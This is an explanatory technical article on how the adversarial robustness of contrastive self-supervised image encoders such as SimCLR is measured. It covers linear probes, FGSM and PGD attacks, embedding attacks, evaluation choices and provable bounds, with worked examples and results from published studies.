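# Adversarial robustness of contrastive self-supervised features, measured with linear probes under FGSM and PGD attacks

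## Contrastive encoders, linear probes and the two attacks

In contrastive pretraining, an image-recognition network learns, without labels, to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. Researchers then reuse the trained network for ordinary tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to the input to cause a mistake. Research on the adversarial robustness of contrastive features measures how easily such changes mislead a simple classifier that works from the outputs of a contrastively trained network.

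Most of this research compares contrastive training with supervised training, in which every training image has a label. The two now reach similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, but that does not imply similar robustness, and published results on robustness conflict. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) concluded that contrastive training makes a network more sensitive to small perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven label-free networks with a supervised one and found that the label-free networks were generally more robust on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

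### Contrastive pretraining with SimCLR

The standard example of the method is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues at Google introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Robustness researchers still use it. For example, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) includes it among the eleven pretraining methods in its experiments.

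Each training step takes a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two altered copies of each, called views, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. Chen and colleagues found that combining cropping with colour distortion gave much better features than any single alteration. Different crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network that sees only cropped views could match the pairs by their colour histograms and learn little about the objects.

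Every view then passes through two networks. The encoder, usually a convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns the view into a feature vector h of 2,048 numbers. A small projection head turns h into a shorter vector z of 128 numbers, and the training loss applies to z. For a positive pair of views i and j the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every view k in the batch except i itself. Sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. The fraction approaches one when zᵢ lies much closer to its partner than to anything else in the batch, so minimising the loss pulls partners together and pushes away the other 2(N − 1) views, called negatives. In the largest batch Chen and colleagues used, 8,192 images, each positive pair had 16,382 negatives. Because the images have no labels, a photograph of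 one cat serves as a negative for a photograph of another. Gupta and colleagues blame these false negatives for the fragility they measured.

The temperature τ controls how much the closest negatives dominate the sum. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.4 to the reference view and another has a similarity of 0. At τ = 0.5, the closer negative counts about 2.2 times as much as the other. At τ = 0.1, it counts about 55 times as much, and training goes almost entirely into separating the reference view from its closest negatives. Chen and colleagues got their best ImageNet accuracy, 64.4%, at a temperature of 0.1. Accuracy fell to 59.7% at 0.05 and to 58.0% at 1.

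After training, researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder, because a linear classifier does better on the encoder's output h than on the head's output z by more than 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest that z loses useful information because the loss trains it to ignore the alterations. To check this, they added rotations to the pretraining and then trained small networks to recover an image's rotation from its h or z vector. With four possible rotations, the networks were right 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% of the time from z, where guessing would give 25%.

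Çağatan and colleagues call only methods that use negatives contrastive, such as SimCLR and the MoCo family. BYOL and DINO also learn from altered views without labels, but they use no negatives, so they are not contrastive in this sense. They often appear beside SimCLR in robustness comparisons.

### The linear probe

An encoder produces features, and a classifier has to produce classes. To bridge the gap, researchers freeze the encoder, which means that they stop changing its weights, and train a linear classifier on its features with labelled images. This classifier is the linear probe. In the notation of Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, the whole system is

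f(x) = W g(x)

where x is the image, g is the frozen encoder and W is a matrix with one row per class. (Chen and colleagues use the letters the other way round: their f is the encoder and their g the projection head.) Each entry of f(x) is the score of one class, a weighted sum of the features, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, W has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, so training adjusts about 2 million weights on top of roughly 23.5 million frozen ones. The usual training loss L is cross-entropy. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

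Researchers first used probes to judge the quality of features. A linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, so high accuracy means that the encoder has already mostly separated the classes. With a linear probe, SimCLR scored 69.3% on ImageNet using a standard ResNet-50 and 76.5% using one four times as wide. The wider network's accuracy matched that of a supervised ResNet-50.

The main advantage of a linear probe in robustness studies is fairness. Fine-tuning, the alternative, updates the encoder with labels and so mixes the effects of pretraining with those of later training. Çağatan and colleagues prioritized linear probes for this reason. Even so, the result depends on both g and W. An unsuitable W can make decent features look fragile, and training W on attacked images (an adversarial probe) gives different figures from training it on clean ones (a standard probe).

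### Adversarial examples and the attacker

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still recognise it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network classifies a picture as a panda, then as a gibbon after an unnoticeable change.

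Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such tiny changes can have so large an effect. When a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The increase therefore grows with the number of values, even if ε stays fixed. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01, each value adds only about 0.0003 on average, but the score rises by almost 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

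A robustness figure means little until the researcher has said what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for a threat model: a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In linear-probe tests the goal is normally any wrong answer. The attacker is "white-box", a term that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies to attackers with full knowledge of the system. For a probe this means knowing the weights of both g and W, which lets the attacker calculate how the loss responds to every pixel:

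∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ (p − e)

The vector p holds the predicted class probabilities, and e has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Their difference is the prediction error. Multiplying by Wᵀ converts it into a direction in feature space, and J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, converts that into a direction in the image. Anyone who knows the weights of g can still differentiate through the frozen encoder, because freezing only keeps training from changing those weights.

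Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful because it covers the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a less informed one, but not the reverse.

The attacker may change only the test image, and the size of the change δ may not exceed the perturbation radius ε. Researchers usually measure this size with the l∞ norm or the l2 norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

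Most digital images store each red, green or blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. An l∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The result must remain a valid image, so attack programs clip any value that leaves the permitted range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

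An l2 radius limits the combined change to all pixels, so a large change to one leaves less for the rest. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small image, allows a change of about 2.3/255 per value. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph, it allows about 0.33/255. Radii from different norms or image sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### FGSM and PGD

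The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from the same 2014 work by Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one full-size step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, up or down. The attack needs a single gradient calculation. For a linear classifier with two classes it is exact, in that no other change within the l∞ radius does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At a radius of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

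A deep encoder is not linear, and the gradient at the clean image can be a poor guide to what happens a full step away. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the purpose of FGSM was speed, and several smaller steps give better results. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack of that kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their study of robustness. Its update is

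xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, normally smaller than ε, and the attack recalculates the gradient at the current image xᵗ before each step. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest point inside it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the radius rather than from x, and a researcher can run it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps. For an l2 radius, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

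A toy image with two grey pixels shows how the attacks can differ. Both pixels have the value 100 and the correct class is "cat". The encoder computes two features:

g₁(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 388

g₂(x) = max(0, 196 − x₁ − x₂)

The probe W has the row (1, 2) for "cat" and the row (0, 0) for "dog". The cat score is therefore g₁ + 2g₂, the dog score is always 0, and the classifier predicts "cat" whenever the cat score is positive. The clean image has a cat score of 12. The radius is 8/255, so each pixel may range from 92 to 108.

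The loss rises as the cat score falls. At the clean image, g₂ is zero, and the score drops by 3 for each level taken off x₁ and by 1 for each level taken off x₂. The gradient of the loss therefore points toward darker values for both pixels, and FGSM moves to (92, 92) in one step. The table compares this with three PGD steps of four levels each, starting from the clean image to keep the arithmetic simple.

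| Attack | Image | g₁ | g₂ | Cat score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 100) | 12 | 0 | 12 | cat |
| FGSM | (92, 92) | −20 | 12 | 4 | cat |
| PGD, step 1 | (96, 96) | −4 | 4 | 4 | cat |
| PGD, step 2 | (92, 100) | −12 | 4 | −4 | dog |
| PGD, step 3 | (92, 104) | −8 | 0 | −8 | dog |

FGSM fails because darkening both pixels switches on g₂, which pushes the cat score back up. PGD's first step also switches on g₂, but PGD then recalculates the gradient. With g₂ active, darkening x₁ still lowers the score but darkening x₂ now raises it, so the second step brightens x₂ and the answer changes to "dog". The third step would take x₁ to 88, but the projection returns it to 92.

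With a random start at (103, 98), the same procedure takes a different route, through (99, 94) and (95, 98) to (92, 102). The cat score falls from 19 to 9, then 1, then −6, so the procedure needs all three steps to succeed.

The point (92, 104) is the worst case within the radius, but a fourth PGD step of four levels would move x₂ back to 100 and raise the score to −4. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, name this fixed step size as one of two reasons PGD can miss damaging perturbations.

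### Accuracy under attack

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a stated attack at a stated radius, and images that it misclassified from the start count as failures. Gupta and colleagues compare encoders with different natural accuracies by their relative drop:

relative drop = (natural accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / natural accuracy

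If one classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 45% under attack and another's falls from 60% to 30%, both have a relative drop of 50%, but the first still classifies 1.5 times as many attacked images correctly. A ranking of encoders can therefore depend on whether a study reports relative drop or accuracy under attack.

Researchers want to know the share of images for which no perturbation within the radius causes an error. Computing this share exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, because it would require finding the maximum of the loss over every allowed δ. An attack searches for that maximum but may not find it. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an image can survive an attack and still be vulnerable, as the toy image does with FGSM. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can lower it. The share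 of images for which a mathematical proof rules out any harmful perturbation is a lower bound.

The evidence on how loose the upper bound is is mixed. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggested to them that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they warned that one can never be certain of having found the worst example. Croce and Hein later ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 published classifiers. They measured lower accuracy than published in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10% for 13 models.

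Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail when the class scores are very large. The probability of the correct class then rounds to one, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one network, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack work. A linear probe can have the same problem, because multiplying W by a large constant enlarges every score without changing any prediction.

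Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, and Croce and Hein propose it as the minimum test for any new defence, but don't claim that it is the strongest attack possible. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, therefore lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy for each model (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

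## Running the test and the choices that change its result

To test a contrastive encoder, a researcher loads its weights, trains a linear probe on its features, attacks test images through the probe and encoder together, and counts how many the classifier still gets right. Choices in these steps can change the result by several percentage points. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) gives settings for most of the procedure. It introduces RoCL, a method that pretrains an encoder on attacked images without labels. Kim, Tack and Hwang tested RoCL mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

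### From the encoder to the score

A network has several outputs that could serve as features. For SimCLR, the usual choice is h, the vector before the projection head, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, produce one vector per patch and often a summary vector, the CLS token. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trains one linear probe on the average patch vector and another on the CLS token, and reports the better result in its main comparison.

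Next, the researcher freezes the encoder's batch-normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use throughout, rescales each internal value by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In training mode, the network calculates both from the current batch of images and also updates a stored running average. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages. For example, if the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored standard deviation is 0.2, evaluation mode turns a value of 0.7 into 1.0. In training mode, a batch with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.25 turns the same value into 0.4. An image's features in training mode therefore depend on the other images in its batch, and an attack on one image alters the features of the rest.

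Freezing the encoder's weights does not stop its stored batch normalization averages from changing while the probe trains. In the forum thread *Is it necessary to set BatchNorm to eval mode when we finetune*, a PyTorch user asks about the official tutorial, which switches off gradients for the frozen layers but then puts the whole model into training mode. As a result, the encoder that the researcher attacks differs slightly from the one they loaded. Another thread, *How to fix the result during inference at models using batchnorm*, recommends switching to evaluation mode and never passing an image through the model in training mode. An example configuration in *Benchmark*, part of the documentation for the self-supervised learning library VISSL, switches on separate settings for freezing and evaluation mode. Encoders pretrained with ACL, another adversarial contrastive method, also require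 a choice of which statistics to use, because they store separate ones for clean and attacked images.

The researcher can now train the probe. Kim and colleagues use these settings:

| Setting | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training images (epochs) | 150 | 150 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Tenfold cuts in learning rate | epochs 30, 50 and 100 | epochs 30, 50 and 100 |
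| Training images | clean | attacked with PGD-10 |
| Perturbation radius | none | 0.0314 (8/255) |
| Attack step size | none | 0.007 (about 1.8/255) |

Ten PGD steps of 0.007 can move a pixel value by up to 0.07, enough to cross the full permitted range of 0.0628 (0.0314 in either direction). For the final test, Kim and colleagues ran PGD with 20, 40 and 100 steps. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered their encoder's adversarial accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

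A standard probe takes little compute because the features of a clean image never change. The encoder can process each image once and every probe can reuse the result, which is how *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers* tries 25 training settings for each type of probe. An attack can't use stored features because it changes the image at every step, so the program must run the encoder again each time and recalculate the gradient through the probe and encoder.

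The attack must also work in pixel units. Most ImageNet encoders expect inputs standardised by subtracting a mean and dividing by about 0.225. Adding a perturbation with a radius of 8/255 after this step changes the original pixels by at most about 1.8/255, which makes the encoder look more robust than it is.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) rounds the image to whole pixel levels after the usual projection and clipping, then saves it as a PNG file and reloads it before scoring. This confirms that the attack works on an image someone could send, although the rounding slightly changes the size of the perturbation.

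When a study attacks each image several times, the image counts as correct only if the probe classifies it correctly every time. The number of attempts varies widely. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tests 42 frozen encoders with linear probes. Its PGD-10 × 5 attack runs ten steps from each of five starts, at each of two step sizes (a quarter and a tenth of the radius), for a total of ten attacks and 100 gradient calculations per image. The deeper reference attack, PGD-200 × 5, needs 2,000 gradient calculations per image. To limit the computation, the study uses 994 test images. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between encoders may be due to chance.

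Encoders that add random noise to their input are harder to test, because the gradient changes each time it is calculated and can send PGD in the wrong direction. Yagoda and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on frozen features from diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise, and reported robustness slightly below that of adversarially trained networks. Their method kept the noise random during testing. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a linear probe on a diffusion model for CIFAR-10 with the noise fixed during the attack. In that test, the features needed robust training to be competitive.

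### Standard and adversarial probes

A standard probe minimises the average loss on clean images:

min over W of E[ L(W g(x), y) ]

An adversarial probe minimises the loss on the worst image within the radius:

min over W of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(W g(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over labelled training images. For each batch, the program approximates the inner maximum by attacking the images with PGD using the current W, then updates W to classify the attacked images correctly. It has to attack again for the next batch because perturbations that caused errors with the old W may not cause errors with the new one.

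Standard and adversarial training of the probe can favour different features. Suppose an encoder computes two features to separate cats from dogs. The first is +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, but an attacker can shift it by up to 3. The second is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.5. Standard training gives the first feature more weight because it separates the clean images more widely. With weights of 2 and 1, a clean cat scores 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but an attacker who can shift both features fully lowers the score by 6.5 to −1.5, so the probe classifies the cat as a dog. A probe that uses only the second feature, with a weight of 1, gives the clean cat a score of 1, and the attacker can't push it below 0.5. Adversarial training of the probe's weights W favours this safer feature without changing the encoder.

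The standard probe therefore measures the robustness of an ordinary classifier trained on the encoder. The adversarial probe comes closer to measuring the most robustness a linear classifier could get from the same features. Kim and colleagues call the second procedure robust linear evaluation and also suggest it as an efficient way to build a robust classifier. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* calls the two procedures standard linear fine-tuning (SLF) and adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF). A third procedure, adversarial full fine-tuning, also changes the encoder.

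On RoCL's ResNet-18, changing from a standard to an adversarial probe raised adversarial accuracy at 8/255 by 7.4 percentage points and lowered natural accuracy by 3.3. On the larger ResNet-50, the same change raised adversarial accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered natural accuracy by 5.2. Comparing one encoder's standard-probe figure with another's adversarial-probe figure could therefore reverse their ranking. The gain is also partly specific to the attack used in training. Kim and colleagues trained their adversarial probes against l∞ perturbations, and accuracy fell by one to five points under l1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

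### Training the probe with FGSM or PGD

Adversarial probes take much longer to train than standard ones. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) timed probe training on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, using one A100 GPU. A standard probe took about 43 minutes, an adversarial probe trained with FGSM took 2 hours and 20 minutes, and one trained with PGD-7 took 12 hours.

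A network trained from scratch on FGSM examples can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi tested whether this also happens when training starts from a robust encoder. They used two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. Zhao and Bagchi mention no contrastive step in that pretraining.

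The probes did not fail in this way at any radius up to 32/255. The table gives adversarial accuracy on Caltech256 with the Swin encoder. Both probes were tested against PGD-10 at the radius used to train them.

| Radius | Probe trained with PGD-7 | Probe trained with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 4/255 | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| 8/255 | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| 16/255 | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| 24/255 | 17.8% | 11.9% |
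| 32/255 | 10.9% | 5.0% |

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that FGSM training is stable here because a probe can't alter the encoder's features, so training has fewer ways to fail. Across five datasets and both encoders, probes trained with FGSM were 0.8 to 3.2 points less robust at 8/255 than probes trained with PGD. At 4/255, where they tested only Swin, the gap was at most 0.7 points. They attribute the gap at large radii to FGSM being a weaker attack, whose perturbations resemble PGD's less as the step size grows.

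The attack used for testing made a much larger difference. On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, the PGD-trained Swin probe kept 69.0% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 52.8% under AutoAttack. The FGSM-trained probe did slightly better under AutoAttack, at 54.3%, but Zhao and Bagchi ran that test on 1,000 images, so a gap of 1.5 points is weak evidence that either method is better. Their PGD-10 figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they report each probe at the point in training when its test robustness peaked. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* describes a more careful design for measuring clean accuracy. It holds back a fifth of the labelled training images for validation and averages five probe runs for each of four pretrained encoders.

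FGSM is a reasonable way to train probes at the usual radii when the encoder is already robust. It is an open question whether it works as well on ordinary contrastive encoders. Their loss may curve more sharply within the radius, which would make a single gradient step less reliable for finding the worst-case perturbation.

### Attacks on the embedding

The attacks so far use a label and a trained probe. An attacker can also ignore both and try to move the feature vector, or embedding, as far as possible from its original position:

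max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of d( g(x + δ), g(x) )

Here d is a measure of distance. This attack suits the common case where the encoder is public and the classifier built on it is private. The search can't start at the clean image because the squared distance and its gradient are both zero there, so attack programs first add a little random noise.

An embedding attack is usually weaker against a particular classifier than an attack on that classifier's own loss. A ViT-B encoder's features have 768 dimensions, but the differences between a ten-class linear probe's scores depend on at most nine directions in that space. The embedding attack may therefore use much of its allowed perturbation on feature changes that don't affect the probe's prediction, while PGD on the classification loss searches only for changes that do.

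Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, based their whole evaluation on embedding attacks. They adapted FGSM and PGD into U-FGSM and U-PGD, which move an image's embedding either away from its starting point or toward another image's embedding. They compared six self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders, including SimCLRv2 and MoCo v2, with a supervised one, at radii of 0.05 and 0.10 (about 13/255 and 26/255).

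The results depended heavily on the number of attack steps. Expressing each displacement as a percentile of the distances between random pairs of images makes encoders with different scales comparable. After five steps at the smaller radius, the median displacement was at the 14th percentile for PixPro, the 44th for SimCLRv2 and the 99th for the supervised network. After 50 steps, it was at the 99.9th percentile for all seven networks. The early differences showed how quickly the attack progressed, not lasting resistance.

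Petrov and Kwiatkowska also defined two risks. Breakaway risk is the chance that an attacked image ends up closer to another random image than to its own clean version. Overlap risk is the chance that two images, each attacked to match the other's features, pass each other in feature space. SimCLRv2 had the lowest breakaway risk, at 0.04%, and AMDIM, another self-supervised encoder, had the highest, at 0.41%. Yet AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk, at 34%, compared with 46% for SimCLRv2 and 92% for both MoCo v2 and the supervised network.

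The breakaway risks could be tiny even if the embeddings were unstable, because each comparison involves only one random image, usually unrelated to the attacked one. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska searched the whole dataset for the clean image nearest to each attacked image, the nearest was the attacked image's own clean version at most 0.1% of the time.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then fine-tuned MoCo v2 on attacked images in three ways. Overlap risk fell from 92% to zero in all three versions, and the nearest clean image was now the right one 17% to 64% of the time. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 67% to between 57% and 60%. To test whether fine-tuning also protected a classifier, they altered pictures of cats to have the embeddings of dogs, and the reverse, and showed them to a linear probe that the attack had not used. The success rate of the shortest attack fell from 34% to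 between 15% and 19%. With 50 steps it barely changed, from 76% to between 72% and 76%, so the large improvement in the label-free measures gave the probe little protection against longer attacks. These attacks did, however, leave more visible distortions in the images for the fine-tuned encoders, which a person could notice.

### Classification, segmentation and depth estimation

One encoder often serves several tasks, so robustness in classification would be more useful if it carried over to the others. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2024) tested this with frozen encoders and a separate linear layer for each task. The tasks were classification, semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and depth estimation (predicting each pixel's distance from the camera). SimCLR's features proved too poor for the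 last two, so the results come from DINO and DINOv2, which train without negative pairs.

Every attack had a radius of 8/255, and most used 20 steps of size 2/255. The embedding attack maximised the l2 distance between clean and attacked features. The task attacks were ordinary PGD for classification, SegPGD for segmentation and DepthPGD for depth. SegPGD gives most weight to correctly classified pixels at first, then gradually increases the weight on misclassified pixels.

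Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested a defence, DeACL, which fine-tunes a copy of the encoder. The copy is trained to keep its features for clean images close to the original encoder's, and its features for attacked images close to its own features for the clean versions. They applied it to a DINO ViT-B/16 using ImageNet images. Each table cell gives the original encoder's result first and the DeACL version's second. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. Depth results are errors, so lower is better.

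| Task and dataset | No attack | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Classification, STL10 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Segmentation, CityScapes | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.06 / 0.31 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
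| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.06 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth v2 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 1.28 / 0.92 | 1.79 / 1.71 |

Protection against the embedding attack carried over to segmentation and depth estimation, though less fully than to classification. There was almost no protection against the task attacks. Running only the embedding attack on CIFAR-10 would give 73% adversarial accuracy for a classifier that ordinary PGD reduces to 2%.

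DeACL's developers had reported much better results against PGD than Kowalczuk and colleagues, who think the difference comes from the data. The developers pretrained, fine-tuned and tested on CIFAR-10, whereas Kowalczuk's group fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. The STL10 results support this explanation, because STL10's images come from ImageNet and it is the one dataset where DeACL clearly helped against PGD. Kowalczuk's group also fine-tuned the encoder at a radius of 4/255 but attacked it at 8/255, and they describe no adversarial training of the linear layers. An adversarially trained probe tested at 4/255 might have given DeACL a better score.

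Other work on DINOv2 found a similar difference between the two kinds of attack. Pulfer and colleagues observed that an attack on one task's loss does the most damage to that task but transfers poorly to others, while their embedding attack harms several tasks at once. They report the embedding attack's strength on each task as a percentage of the damage done by that task's own attack. For depth estimation, *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that a task-independent attack on the network's attention layers did not outperform DepthPGD, and that attacking only the embedding was even less effective.

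### What to report

Two robustness figures are comparable only if both studies state how they obtained them. At a minimum, a reader needs:

- the encoder's weights and pretraining data, the output used as features, and the batch-normalisation mode;
- the type of probe, its training settings, and the attack and radius used to train it if it is adversarial;
- the loss that the test attack maximises, and whether it uses the probe or only the embedding;
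- the norm and radius in pixel units, the number and size of steps, and the number of random starts;
- how the study handles clipping, rounding and any randomness in the encoder;
- the number of test images, how the researchers chose the final probe, and its natural accuracy.

In their appendix, Kim and colleagues list the radii and step counts of their test attacks but not the step size. They also give the larger l∞ radius as 0.072, about 18/255, while their results table labels it 16/255. Someone repeating the experiment would have to guess which radius produced the published results.

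## What can be proved about a linear classifier on frozen features

An attacker can change a linear probe's class scores only by moving the feature vector, so the distance the features move limits how much the scores can change. Nern and colleagues used this to prove two theorems, one about the average loss and one about single predictions. Both hold for any encoder, however it was pretrained.

### A limit on the loss

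The displacement D(x) of an image x is the largest l2 distance its features can move when the image is perturbed within the allowed radius. An embedding attack searches for a perturbation that maximises this distance.

The first theorem limits the gap between the average loss on attacked images and the average loss on clean ones. For cross-entropy it is

adversarial loss − natural loss ≤ 2 · R(W) · (average of D(x))

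where R(W) is the length of the longest row of W. Each class score is the dot product of a row of W with the features, and a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). No score can therefore change by more than R(W) · D(x). Cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in a score, because the correct class can lose points while its rivals gain them. Averaging over the images gives the theorem. Other losses, including some for regression, need a different constant and a different measure of the size of W.

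This version applies to a fixed set of images. To cover all images from the same source, Nern and colleagues add a term for sampling error. This term is valid only if the loss has an upper limit and the images were not used to train the probe. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the term is about 1.4% of that limit.

Measuring the average displacement requires no labels or probe, so one measurement bounds the loss gap for every linear task on those images. Nern and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes. They pretrained a small network to predict a shape's orientation, then trained four linear probes on its features to predict scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. At an l∞ radius of 16/255, the average displacement was 23.8 after ordinary pretraining and 2.29 after adversarial pretraining. The four loss gaps, divided by the size of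 W, ranged from 1.20 to 3.32 after ordinary pretraining and from 0.02 to 0.10 after adversarial pretraining.

### A condition for a safe prediction

The second theorem concerns one image. Suppose the probe predicts class y, and let j be any other class. Write W_y and W_j for their rows in W. After an attack, the gap between their scores is

(W_y − W_j) · g(x + δ) = (W_y − W_j) · g(x) + (W_y − W_j) · (g(x + δ) − g(x))

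The first term on the right is the gap on the clean image. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term can lower it by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ · D(x). Class y therefore stays ahead of class j if

D(x) < (score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

With a gap of 3 and a norm of 2, no feature displacement below 1.5 can change the prediction. If the features move by 1.4, the gap is still at least 3 − 2 × 1.4 = 0.2. If they move by 1.6, the guarantee no longer applies, but the prediction changes only if the features move in nearly the worst direction.

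The condition must hold for every rival class, and the runner-up doesn't always set the limit. A class that trails by 4 points, but whose weight vector differs from the predicted class's by a norm of 5, allows a displacement of only 4/5 = 0.8. Multiplying W by a constant leaves these limits unchanged because it scales the gap and the norm equally. The condition guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

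### Why an attack does not give a certificate

The condition depends on the true maximum D(x). Nern and colleagues estimated it with a 20-step PGD attack on the features, which finds only a lower bound. If PGD finds a displacement of 1.2 and the limit is 1.5, the image appears safe, but a better attack might move the features by 1.7. So although the theorem is proved, checking its condition with PGD does not certify that an image is robust.

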